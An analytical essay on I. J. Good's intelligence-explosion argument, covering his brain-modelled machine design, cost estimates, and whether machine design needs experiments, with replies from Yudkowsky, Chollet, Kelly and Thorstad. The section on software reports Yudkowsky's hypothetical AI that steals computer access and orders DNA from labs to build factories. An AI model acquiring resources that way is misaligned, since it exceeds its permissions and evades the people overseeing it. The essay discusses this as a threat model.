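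Good called his own version "MARK III". He added a central control, which he identified with a region deep in the brain that the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had proposed. The control promotes activity in the cortex when there is little and inhibits it when there is a lot. This keeps an assembly from taking over the whole cortex and allows a much greater variety of assemblies. It also explains why the net should be "umbrella-shaped, with the spikes filling a cone". The canopy apparently corresponds to the cortex and the spikes to its links with the control.

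He also added the subassembly, a smaller group of neurons within an assembly, with denser connections among themselves. An assembly, which might represent a word or a familiar phrase, dominates the cortex for about half a second, while the person is conscious of it. Then it tires and breaks up. Some of its subassemblies stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds, but don't dominate the cortex. Which assembly fires next depends on sensory input, the assembly that has just fired and all the subassemblies still active, so a thought can influence what a person thinks several seconds later.

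Good's best example is A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Suppose Aitken had one assembly for each of the ten digits. The current digit cannot determine the next, because a 5 comes before different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch he had memorised, any six in a row do determine the next. After 415926, for instance, comes 5. Each of the six assemblies leaves behind subassemblies that die out at different times, so those still active show which digits he has recited and in what order. If Aitken recited too slowly, too many would die out, so an investigator could learn something about how long subassemblies last from the slowest speed he could manage.

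To estimate the size of an assembly, Good borrowed a method of indexing documents with punched cards. Each card has N places for holes, and each index term has its own random selection of v places. To record m terms on one card, the librarian punches all the places that belong to any of them. The card can carry the greatest variety of patterns when about half its places are punched, which means that:

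(1 − v/N)ᵐ = ½

Good took m to be 20 because he considered Twenty Questions "a reasonably fair game". Then v/N is 0.034. If the brain is equally economical, each word uses about a thirtieth of the cortex, or some 170 million neurons, and each neuron is used for many words. Good called this "not much better than a guess", since the brain is not a collection of punched cards.

The overlaps matter because they hold the associations between thoughts. By chance, two unrelated assemblies share a thirtieth of a thirtieth of the cortex, which is still more than five million neurons. When one fires soon after the other, the connections among these shared neurons change slightly, and they begin to form subassemblies that belong to both. If assemblies B and C have just been active, their combined pull on a third assembly, A, is:

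|A·B| + |A·C| − |A·B·C|

Here |A·B| is the current strength of the subassemblies that A and B share, and the last term corrects for counting the subassemblies common to all three twice. The assembly with the strongest total pull, including a contribution from the central control, is the most likely to fire next. So the net retrieves a thought much as the imaginary library retrieves a document.

The overlap shrinks quickly as the number of assemblies grows. Six unrelated assemblies share about seven neurons, and seven share fewer than one. Good did not think this a serious handicap, because statisticians usually find they can ignore effects that depend on so many things at once.

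### How the machine would learn

In Good's proposed learning rule, each artificial synapse has one of a fixed set of strengths. Its strength has a small probability of rising one step when the synapse helps to fire or inhibit a neuron, and a small probability of falling one step when the synapse goes unused for a certain time.

The probabilities have to be small because the same synapses are used often. Suppose a million synapses help to fire an assembly and each has one chance in a thousand of moving up. About a thousand of them get stronger, which may be enough to leave a trace. If all million moved up every time, they would soon reach full strength, and the net could no longer learn from using them. A strong synapse is also less likely than a weak one to move up and more likely to move down. Separate steps help memories last because a synapse stays exactly where it is until it jumps. When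 enough of the synapses behind a memory have moved down, the memory loses detail.

A teacher would guide this process by reward and punishment, and "the instruction of the machine will resemble that of a child". Making the machine "something of a robot", with sight, touch and perhaps artificial limbs, would help the teacher see what it was doing. In the lecture, Good added that a machine might reward itself whenever it found a better way to classify its experiences, as a child enjoys understanding things. To do this it would need some measure of how simple a hypothesis is, though a rough one might be enough.

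Good expected a machine's early learning to be the hardest to make possible. A baby's ability to become familiar with objects and sounds seemed to him more remarkable than anything in its later intellectual development. If so, he reasoned, most of the difficulty would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape.

### Language and meaning

The first machine would need ordinary language so that its teacher could teach it quickly and it could later teach the teacher. One way to provide this would be to invent what Good called a canonical language, in which every statement has a single standard form. He thought this would be extremely difficult and perhaps logically impossible, and the designers would have to solve all the problems of semantics, the study of meaning, before they started. With a neural net, they could leave much of this work to the machine, which would pick up meanings by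 reinforcement, as a child does.

In Good's theory, the meaning of a statement consists of the subassemblies that remain active after someone hears it. Two statements with nearly the same meaning leave nearly the same subassemblies active, even if they share no words. Good expected a machine that stored meanings this way to need fewer links. If each proposition can be expressed in a hundred ways, the machine would also reduce the storage needed for the propositions themselves by a factor of 100.

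Meaning would also let the machine go beyond its experience. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs, far too many to learn by counting how often each pair occurs together. People can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" even if they have never associated the two before, because they know that "bus" goes with "fare". Good suggested that the machine could find groups of words that occur in similar company, which he called clumps. An assembly might then form for a whole clump, perhaps the one for "vehicle", and what the machine knew about buses would carry over to ferries. He called ensuring this "one of the most vital problems" in the design, but he could explain only roughly how subassemblies might do it.

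### What it would cost

Good estimated that simulating a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. This implies ten billion neurons, the number he had given for the whole brain in his lecture. With Goriely's range of 61 to 99 billion neurons, the simulation would cost 610 to 990 billion dollars at the same price per neuron.

Good doubted that more than "a millikeynes" would be forthcoming, meaning a thousandth of Carter's figure for Keynes, or about 280 million dollars at the exchange rate of the time. He remarked that even this might be hard to get "without first building the machine!" At ten dollars each, 280 million dollars would buy 28 million artificial neurons, less than 1 per cent of the number he gave for the cortex. A cortex of five billion neurons would fit this budget only if the price fell to about six cents each. Good expected electronic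 parts to become much smaller and cheaper, but the gap between budget and cost helps to explain why he cared so much about economy.

Good valued the machine at a megakeynes, which is a billion times as much as a millikeynes, so even a very small chance of success would justify the expense, provided the machine turned out to be a benefit and not a disaster. But a value that large would justify almost any expense, so the calculation is not much help in deciding how much to spend.

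Good's guess that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary intelligence matters more for the intelligence explosion, but he doesn't say what the extra money would buy. If it would buy more neurons, his remarks about animals give mixed evidence about whether they would be enough. In the lecture, he says a chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as a person's, which suggests that a small difference in the brain can make a large difference to the intellect. But in the monograph, he cites an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and adds, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If no whales are, then tripling the number of neurons is not enough to produce ultraintelligence.

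Good's remark about apes supports the guess somewhat better. If most of the difficulty lies in reaching an ape's intelligence, the step from an ordinary person to something much cleverer may be comparatively easy. But the remark is also only Good's opinion, and neither opinion yields a factor of two.

### Trading ingenuity for size

Good thought the cost would depend partly on the designers' skill, since "money and complication can be traded for ingenuity in design". He suggested that a well-designed machine of 10⁹ components might be "educable" to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed one of 10¹³ components might be equally good.

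The careless machine has 10,000 times as many components as the well-designed one. Halving that number 13 times would reduce it by a factor of 8,192, so the difference is a little more than 13 halvings. If each component costs as much as an artificial neuron, the careless machine costs a hundred trillion dollars and the well-designed one ten billion.

Good meant these figures as an illustration, introducing them with "for example" and putting "say" before each. He does not claim that 10⁹ components is the fewest that could work or that ingenuity could never save more than a factor of 10,000. Still, the example shows how much he thought a better designer might achieve without more equipment, which is the kind of gain an intelligence explosion needs. People not clever enough to find the economical design could still build the first machine if they had enough money, and its first contribution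 might be a cheaper version of itself.

### Compared with the AI systems of 2026

Good was right about much of this. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural nets whose abilities come mainly from connection strengths learned in training. They learned language from examples, and their designers did not first have to invent a canonical language or finish the theory of meaning. Many of them can also run ordinary programs and search large collections of documents, much as Good's net would use its computer and its information store. He also suggested giving every index term and every document a list of numbers, and judging the relevance of one to the other by the correlation between their lists. Search systems today often compare words and documents in a similar way.

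The hardware is parallel too, though less so than Good imagined. A modern AI chip does thousands of calculations at once, but it runs so fast that the same circuits can do the work of many artificial neurons in turn. This puts it somewhere between the ultraparallel machine and the "classical" one that he could not quite rule out. The connections between the artificial neurons are numbers in the computer's memory, so they don't need radio links.

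The greatest difference is in the training. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. After each batch of predictions, backpropagation calculates how a small change in each connection strength would affect the error, and the training program adjusts the strengths to reduce it. In Good's scheme, the strength of a synapse goes up or down by chance, without any calculation of which synapses caused an error. Developers of language models also use reinforcement, but usually after the model has learned a great deal from text.

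These systems also owe little to the anatomy of the brain. They have no umbrella shape and no central control like Penfield's, and their designers did not have to copy a brain. Brain mapping is still some way from making that possible. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that a map of a whole mouse brain would take about five years and cost 100 million dollars. So far, designers have made more progress by finding architectures and training methods that work than by gaining the better understanding of brains and thought that Good considered necessary. They often do not know very well why the methods work.

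## The case that designing machines is intellectual work

The best defence of the premise that designing machines is intellectual work starts from the difference between designing a machine and building one. A design specifies what the parts are, how they fit together and how the whole should work. Someone can produce a design at a desk and leave the building and testing to others.

### Babbage's engine

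In his 1958 lecture, Good lists devices that people had invented to help with thinking. One is a complicated calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never completed, for which Good blames the British Treasury. Babbage also designed a second machine, Difference Engine No. 2, to calculate and print mathematical tables. He drew it up between 1847 and 1849, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Difference Engine No.2*, and the Science Museum in London finished building the main part in June 1991. The engine worked, which showed that the design had been basically sound for 140 years without anyone knowing it.

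The drawings did not fully specify the machine, however. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* explains that they left out the materials, the methods of manufacture and the tolerances (how far each part can differ from its intended size), so the builders needed new drawings. The builders' own account, Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine*, adds that the originals contained layout errors, omissions and redundancies. The builders had expected to build a small test section in one year, but it took four.

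So somebody had to finish Babbage's design, but that was also design work. People found the errors by studying the drawings closely, and a more careful designer might have found them the same way. Tolerances are harder to settle at a desk, because the designer has to know how accurately a workshop can cut a gear. But the designer can learn this from other people's experience if they have written it down.

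### The weak and strong readings

Good's premise about designing machines has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that design is one of the intellectual activities, so a machine that surpasses people at all of them also surpasses people at design. The strong reading is that design requires only thought, so a sufficiently clever machine could design a better one without new experiments.

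Good asserts only the weak reading. He writes that the design of machines "is one of these intellectual activities", which leaves open what else a designer may need. Physics is an intellectual activity too, and physicists need particle accelerators. Good expected the design of the first machine to depend on experiment as well as theory. The objection that designers need experiments therefore applies to the strong reading but not to anything he wrote.

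The weak reading is enough for the machine to improve on itself, as long as it has the equipment that its makers had. Write D(x, R) for the best machine that x can design with resources R, which include laboratories, computers and money. The earlier comparison between the first machine M and its makers P then becomes:

D(M, R) > D(P, R) ≥ M

If M has less equipment than P had, the first inequality may fail, because a better designer without a laboratory may do worse than an ordinary one with a laboratory. But the makers' equipment would normally still be available, so the condition is not hard to meet.

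The weak reading does much less to show that the improvement would be fast. Suppose that a design takes people two years, of which they spend one thinking and one waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a thousand times as fast gets through the thinking in about nine hours, but the whole project still takes it a year. In general, if experiments take up a fraction e of the time and the machine thinks s times as fast as people, the project speeds up by a factor of:

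1 / [e + (1 − e)/s]

However large s is, this factor can never exceed 1/e, which is 2 if experiments take half the time and 10 if they take a tenth of it.

An explosion could still happen under these conditions, since steady gains of 50 per cent compound quickly even if every generation takes a year. But the weak reading alone does not support the "speed explosion", which also requires the time spent on experiments to shrink.

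A defender of Good can get this result without the strong reading, by assuming only that better designers need fewer experiments or can run them faster. If the machine in the example needed only a tenth of the experiments, it would finish in a little over five weeks instead of a year.

### Theory in place of trials

Good gave one reason to expect such savings when he discussed the perceptron. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was trying to prove theorems about which perceptrons would learn to separate different classes of pictures. Good thought this was worth attempting because relying on simulation alone might require a very large number of experiments, and correct theoretical results would "cut the simulation work down considerably".

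The punched cards that Good compared with the brain are a small example of this. Suppose a card has 1,000 places for holes and must record 20 index terms. A librarian could find the best number of holes per term by trying one hole, then two, then three, and testing a batch of cards each time. But a librarian who knows that about half the places should end up punched can calculate the answer, 34, without any trials.

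Theory saves experiments only if it is correct. Rosenblatt had recently told a symposium that his new mathematical work superseded his earlier work and was also wrong. Good concluded that people would have to judge the perceptrons largely by experimental results, which as far as he knew nobody had properly reported. So theory may save few experiments in a young field, which is when designers would most like its help.

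Good also contrasted natural evolution, which he called "extremely wasteful and blind", with artificial selection, which people can control intelligently. Mutations occur without regard to what an animal needs, and most of those that have any effect are harmful. An engineer who finds out why a machine overheats can go straight to the changes that might cool it. This is a good reason to think that design needs fewer trials than evolution did, but it could still need many, because evolution, as Good acknowledged, had a very long time and a wide area to work in. Artificial selection also requires somebody to produce the candidates and compare them.

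### Learning more from each result

A cleverer designer may also learn more from each experiment. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks which kinds of research would speed up if researchers thought faster. Theoretical mathematics is limited almost entirely by thought, but high-energy physics has to wait for accelerators, and he says astronomers who thought twice as fast would merely be "twice as frustrated about telescope time". But he distinguishes faster scientists from smarter ones, who might learn more from existing data or ask better questions.

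Yudkowsky suspects that most research is limited more by thought, like mathematics, than by instruments, like astronomy, because most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the bottleneck, he reasons, people would keep them running, as astronomers and particle physicists do. This is suggestive, but the closures could also reflect a shortage of people to do manual work such as loading samples.

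Asking better questions can reduce the number of tests a designer needs. Suppose a chip has 1,024 speed settings, and the designer wants the fastest one at which it runs without errors. Working up from the slowest setting could take 1,023 tests. Repeatedly testing near the middle of the remaining settings and discarding the half that the result rules out takes ten. If the designer has already used theory to narrow the answer to 16 settings, four tests are enough.

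But no designer, however clever, can be sure of finding the right one of 16 settings in fewer than four tests, because each test has only two outcomes. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit, that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses. He argues that people are nowhere near this limit. In the story, a very intelligent human race receives a picture of about four million bits from another universe, then another every ten years, and works out a good deal of that universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

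This comes close to the strong reading, but it is a claim about which hypotheses such a mind would think of, not which it would know to be true. Newton's theory predicts practically the same three frames, and Yudkowsky allows that general relativity might not be the leading hypothesis at that stage. Deciding between the two takes other evidence, such as the orbit of Mercury. A designer also needs more evidence when several designs look promising and only some of them would work. Even the people in the story do not rely on thought alone, since they read the physics papers of the other universe's inhabitants and send orders to its laboratories before they build anything there.

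### Tests inside a computer

Simulation can replace some physical tests. Engineers simulate a new chip in detail and correct many of its faults before a factory makes it. They can do this because they know very well how the chip's components behave. Simulation is much less useful where the relevant facts are unknown, because it cannot reveal an effect that its programmers left out.

Yudkowsky suggested that predicting protein structures might be a purely cognitive problem. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and determining that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 the AI program AlphaFold could predict many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory methods. Computation therefore replaced a great deal of experiment, much as Yudkowsky had hoped. But AlphaFold depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from a large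 collection of structures that laboratories had determined over several decades.

For some machines, a simulation can do the machine's job. A neural net simulated on an ordinary computer can recognise faces or translate sentences, whereas a simulated bridge cannot carry traffic. If the machine to be designed is itself a program, the designer can run it as soon as it is written, without having to build a separate physical object.

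### The argument from software

A program can be redesigned, copied and run on existing computers, so its designers do not have to wait for a factory. This is important to Yudkowsky's case for a fast explosion. He imagines an AI system that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to more computers, and improves a great deal before it needs any new kind of chip. He expects a system with these options to build new chip factories last, because they take so long to become useful.

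In their 2012 survey *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list several advantages that digital minds would have over human ones. They could run on much more hardware than a skull can hold, send signals internally much faster than nerves do, and carry out long sequences of steps quickly. People could also copy and edit them, which matters most for design. A designer can copy a program, change one part of the copy, compare it with the original, and discard the copy if it is worse. Nobody can do this with a brain. The comparison is an experiment, so the argument from software shows that some experiments can take very little time and effort, not that thought alone is enough.

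Copying also helps with the difficulty that a team of people might design better than a single machine. Yudkowsky describes a 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than fifty thousand people who voted on their moves. The team could not copy its best players' skill to everyone else, as a team of programs could. As Yudkowsky notes, Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, so his victory is weaker evidence than it seems that people combine their abilities badly. Still, copying a program is much faster than training a second expert, which takes years.

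Some work has to be done in order, so it cannot be shared out among more people. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could have invented the transistor before somebody else had discovered electricity, however many researchers were available. He estimates that a 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ steps one after another in a day. A conversation that had run without a break for the last 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would have reached only about 10¹² remarks. A processor's step is far simpler than a remark, so these figures do not measure how much thinking gets done, but they suggest that a machine could get through a long chain of thoughts that each depend on the last much sooner than any number of people.

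The argument from software suits today's AI systems better than the machine Good described. His artificial neural net was a physical object, and a second one would have cost about as much as the first. Today's neural nets are mostly stored as numbers, which anyone with the file can copy in minutes or hours.

The copy still needs a computer to run on, though, and a new design needs much more. A neural net with a new architecture can do nothing useful until it has been trained, and its designers usually cannot tell how good it is until they have tested it. Training and testing both take computing power. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to an explosion in software alone, since progress may require experiments that use a lot of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence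 Explosion?* (2025) points out that researchers can use less of it by designing their experiments more carefully and choosing better ones to run. This is the same saving as in the case of the chip with 1,024 settings, but researchers would have to measure how large it is in AI research.

### Directing the work of others

A designer can have others carry out the experiments a design needs. Architects do not lay bricks, and the head of a laboratory may seldom touch the equipment. An ultraintelligent machine could likewise do the thinking and tell people or other machines what to build and measure. Good already gives the machine a large computer "at its beck and call", and letting it direct a laboratory too would be a small step.

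Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that gets physical work done without hands of its own. It e-mails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised a 72-hour turnaround, and uses the proteins they make to build tiny factories. But it has to wait for the proteins, and for a machine that thought a million times as fast as a person, 72 hours would be equivalent to more than 8,000 years. It could work on other problems in the meantime, but it could make no progress on anything that depended on the proteins until they arrived.

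An ultraintelligent machine would also need money and people willing to follow its instructions. Babbage had both for a time while building his first Difference Engine, which he expected to finish in a few years. After eleven years, Times Higher Education reports, he had only half of the 25,000 parts. A decade later he had little more to show, and the government gave up on the project.

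## The case that design also needs experiments, equipment and many people

Good expected people to design the first machine by successive approximation, using "speculation, theory, and experiment" rather than thought alone. Someone who works this way makes a guess, builds or calculates something from it, sees how far wrong it was and makes a better guess.

### What Good wanted to test

Good thought one design question might need an experiment. Flattened out, the cortex would be about 50 cm square but only 2 mm thick, and he suspected that cell assemblies might not work in a thicker one. He hoped somebody could settle this mathematically. If not, he suggested trying an artificial net 50 neurons deep and 10,000 by 10,000 across, after some smaller ones. Such a net would have five billion neurons, as many as he allowed for the whole cortex, and at ten dollars each they would cost 50 billion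 dollars.

With experiments on this scale in prospect, it is easy to see why he wanted more theory. Without it, he wrote, "the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive". One of his own calculations shows how theory could help. Suppose that a fraction b of the neurons is active at any moment, that each neuron has m inhibitory synapses, and that a signal at any one of these stops the neuron from firing. A neuron then escapes inhibition with probability (1 − b)ᵐ, and the active fraction cannot be larger than the fraction that escapes:

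b < (1 − b)ᵐ

If b is 1/15, m can be at most 39. (The monograph gives 52, which does not fit the formula.) An experimenter who accepted the assumptions would not have to try nets with hundreds of inhibitory synapses per neuron. But Good called the assumptions artificial.

Good's remark that "the experiments will be laborious and expensive" refers only to tests of his theory of meaning, not to prototypes of the machine. But he wanted to use that theory in the design, so the designers would presumably have to pay for those tests too.

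None of this contradicts the design premise, which leaves open what a designer needs besides thought. It would contradict the stronger claim that thought is enough, unless Good was describing only the people who design the first machine. That reading has some support, because all his remarks about experiment concern the first machine, and he says that speculation has to play its largest part early on. An ultraintelligent machine would start with a better theory and could study itself as a working example. Good also expected it to record all its experiences in detail with exact times, so it would have much better data about its own workings than he had about the brain.

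On the other hand, Good calls successive approximation "the usual scientific method", and he wanted experiments because important facts were unknown, not because people think slowly. A machine trying out a new principle would also lack important facts. Good never discusses how the machine would design its successors, so the text does not settle whether it would need experiments. He probably took experiment to be part of all design and did not consider how much it would slow the explosion.

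### Forty-eight propellers

Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) shows in detail how engineers can use experiments when they lack the theory they need. It uses the example of the aircraft propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford University in 1917.

Propeller designers did have some theory. A propeller blade works like a wing that moves in a circle, and engineers had been calculating its forces since the nineteenth century. Corson, of the Langley Aeronautical Laboratory, thought the early theory agreed remarkably well with experience, given its simple assumptions. But the calculations needed corrections, for example for the shape of the blade and for the way the propeller disturbs the air ahead of it. *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* describes these corrections as "far from satisfactory", because they rested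 either on experimental data or on uncertain assumptions. A designer could therefore calculate roughly how a propeller would perform, but had less reason to trust the theory when choosing between two similar ones.

Durand, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, describes how he and Lesley set about filling the gap. They built a wind tunnel from a wooden frame and varnished cotton, for model propellers about three feet in diameter. In each run they held the wind steady, usually at about 30 or 40 miles an hour, and varied the speed at which the model turned. A lever and weights measured its thrust. To measure torque, the twisting force on the shaft, they cut the shaft and joined the two halves with a coiled spring. An electrical contact on each side of the spring closed once per turn, and when the two closed together the experimenter heard a click in a telephone receiver. Under load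 the spring twisted and the clicks stopped. The experimenter then moved the brush of one contact round until the clicks returned, and calculated the torque from the angle it had moved.

From these measurements they could work out the efficiency, which is the useful power divided by the power supplied:

efficiency = T × V / (2π × n × Q)

Here T is the thrust, V the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and Q the torque.

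The method is called parameter variation. If two model propellers differ only in pitch, which is how far a propeller would move forward in one turn if it were a screw in wood, any difference in their efficiency at the same speeds is due to the pitch. The designer can use this result without knowing why pitch has that effect. Testing every combination of three values of one feature and two values of each of four others requires 48 models (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). These tests also show whether the best pitch for a narrow blade is the best for a wide one. With ten values of each of the five features, the designer would need 100,000 models.

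Theory also kept the work manageable by letting engineers test small propellers in place of large ones. For propellers of the same shape, efficiency depends mainly on V/(nD), the number of diameters (D) the propeller advances per turn. A three-foot model turning 1,500 times a minute in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has the same ratio as a nine-foot propeller turning 1,250 times a minute on an aeroplane flying at 100 miles an hour.

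But the tips of the large propeller move two and a half times as fast as those of the model, and the ratio does not reflect this difference. Mixson (1928) reported that five full-size propellers were consistently less efficient in flight than in model tests, probably because of the higher tip speeds. Engineers had to run further experiments to find out how far they could trust the results from models.

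Engineers then used the data to avoid other experiments. *The Application of Propeller Test Data to Design and Performance Calculations* plots the results for six of Durand's propellers so that a designer can read off the pitch and diameter of a propeller for a new aeroplane. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* shows that, under ordinary flight conditions, plotting the speed of the air behind a propeller against the speed of its tips, each relative to the speed of flight, gives a straight line. The slope of the line depends chiefly on the width of the blades and its position on their pitch, so a designer can estimate the line for a similar propeller that nobody has tested.

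The example is better evidence that a clever engineer needed experiments in 1917 than that an ultraintelligent machine would need them. Physicists had known the equations that govern the flow of air since the 1840s, but nobody could solve them for a turning propeller. Engineers used the wind tunnel partly because the calculation was too long to do. A machine with enough computing power could have done more of the calculation and tested fewer models, but it would still have had to check its approximations by experiment, as aircraft designers do today.

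### Experiments that take calendar time

Some experiments are slow no matter who runs them. The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes this his main point in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that an AI more intelligent than people appears on a certain day in 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

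Kelly's main examples are cancer and ageing. Nobody can find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about everything biologists have published, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Getting them means waiting for cells and animals to age, and a cleverer scientist cannot speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulating a cell would help, but somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, and that check can go no faster than the cells do. He also says that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

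The last claim is too strong. Einstein's theory of 1915 explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859, so a better theory has come from old data at least once. But Kelly is right about the cells, and right that existing data run out.

The more serious weakness is that none of this is about designing machines. Experiments in biology can go only as fast as cells do, but an engineer testing a new chip doesn't have to wait for it to age, except to find out how long it lasts. Testing a program takes as long as the program takes to run. Kelly's principle that tests must keep pace with their targets is therefore a reason to expect fast progress where the targets are fast.

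Kelly also accepts most of what Good's argument requires. He has "no doubt" that a very intelligent AI would speed up science, and he expects it to ask questions that no person would ask. He refutes the idea that everything would change within a day or a year, but Good set no such timetable. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, published on The Technium, Kelly adds that solving problems also takes imagination and perseverance, which people can supply. This does not count against Good's machine, which by definition also surpasses people at imaginative work.

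### How much a mind must learn from its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more general objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), which presents intelligence as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, he suggests, and children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. Improving the brain alone would then be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else.

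Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agrees that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but denies that it follows that the mind needs a lot. His simplest example is a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

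(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

This is ½ before the first toss and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who knows from the start that the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time will predict better at first. But after a couple of hundred tosses the rule gives nearly the same answer, and it would have worked equally well for any other coin. General methods of learning can make up for a lack of special knowledge with fairly little data.

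The coin example also shows a limit to what intelligence can do. After 200 tosses, an estimate of the bias is typically wrong by about three percentage points. If the tosses are the only evidence, any observer, however intelligent, needs a hundred times as many, or 20,000, to reduce the error to a tenth of that. The same limit applies to designers comparing machines. Suppose one machine succeeds at a task 73 per cent of the time and a new version 74 per cent. The designer has to try each machine about 16,000 times to make the difference twice its usual random error. If the new version succeeds 83 per cent of the time, about 135 trials of each are enough.

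Large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones, so better designers may need fewer tests. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky gives this reason. The advantage lasts only as long as there are large improvements left to find.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to Chollet is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. People had built up knowledge of the game over many centuries, and even the most talented player needs strong opponents to learn from. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone and surpassed every human player after three days. This is good evidence that a machine can outdo a human culture at something without growing up in it. But the program still needed experience. It played nearly five million games in those three days, or about 19 a second, which was possible because a computer can reproduce a game of Go exactly.

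Chollet also argues, less successfully, that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and mostly they do not. Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all of much the same size and design, so the differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. By Chollet's reasoning, someone watching the cleverest chimpanzees could have concluded that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

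### Work for many people

Chollet also argues that no individual could build an AI more intelligent than people. He says it would take a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and accumulated mathematics, and that the resulting AI could no more design its own superior than "any of us" can. This again contrasts what one person can do with what a team can do, but here the team is all of civilisation.

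The reply is again that copies of a machine can form a team, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned. Yudkowsky makes the related point that it hardly matters from the outside whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred if it pursues its goals coherently. Chollet expects slow progress partly because each generation of scientists has to study longer to reach the frontier of a growing field. Copying avoids this problem too, and Thorstad, who is skeptical of the intelligence explosion, accepts that machines would have an advantage here.

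This reply works only for the thinking, and only if there are enough computers to run the copies and the copies do not all make the same mistakes. At Stanford, Lesley took charge of the experiments when Durand was called to Washington in April 1917, and a copy of Durand could have done the same. But a thousand copies of Durand would still have had to share one wind tunnel. They could have designed more tunnels, but someone would still have had to build them, sawing the boards and stretching the cotton.

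Chollet goes too far in the other direction when he says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast while their computers ran at the usual speed. He guesses that progress would be perhaps 50 times as fast, since the researchers would choose experiments that finished sooner and used less computing power. Even if his figure is wrong, it would be surprising if such researchers made no difference.

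### Ideas that get harder to find

Even designers with all the equipment they want may find each improvement harder than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are near the surface and easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of pharmaceutical research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

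Thorstad's most relevant example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He cites an economic study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that the productivity of research on chips fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on researchers and equipment. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

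That seems right, but the same figures show that growth need not be slow when ideas get harder to find. Forty-three years allows about 21 doublings, which multiply the number of transistors by more than two million. If the difficulty rose steadily, each doubling took about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If the chips themselves did the research, and each doubling increased the amount of research by more than 15 per cent, the doublings would come faster and faster. Twice as many transistors might run twice as many artificial researchers, an increase of 100 per cent.

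So the reply that slower growth may still be fast answers Thorstad's point about ideas, but it is weaker once equipment is considered. Chip research also requires factories that cost billions of dollars, and more artificial researchers do not automatically bring more factories. Chips also face a physical limit. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best ones are already only about ten atoms across.

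More transistors also do not bring proportionately more intelligence. Thorstad reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasting. The game ratings are less discouraging than they look, because a linear rise in rating represents an exponential rise in the odds of winning. On the usual scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred times as many. It is not clear that linear gains in weather forecasting can be interpreted the same way.

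### When a bottleneck slows growth and when it stops it

A bottleneck is a single part of a process that holds up the rest. Slow experiments can be a bottleneck. If they take up a tenth of the time and get no faster, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad applies the same limit to mining, building factories and generating electricity, on which machine design also depends, and nobody is likely to make all of these thousands of times faster overnight.

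Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks establishes less than he later concludes from it. He first says that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, but in his summary he says that one is enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". A process that is only ten times as fast as before still does fifty years' work in five. If every new machine needed a new factory that took two years to build, and design took no time, the building time would limit how often improvements came, but gains of 50 per cent every two years would still compound into an explosion.

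The outcome is different if each generation needs more of something scarce. Suppose that every new machine uses twice as much electricity as the last and that the supply grows by 3 per cent a year. The supply then takes about 23 years to double, so each generation comes about 23 years after the last. The machines go on improving, but too slowly to count as an explosion. Thorstad's stronger statement is true in cases like this one, and he would need to show that machine design is one of them.

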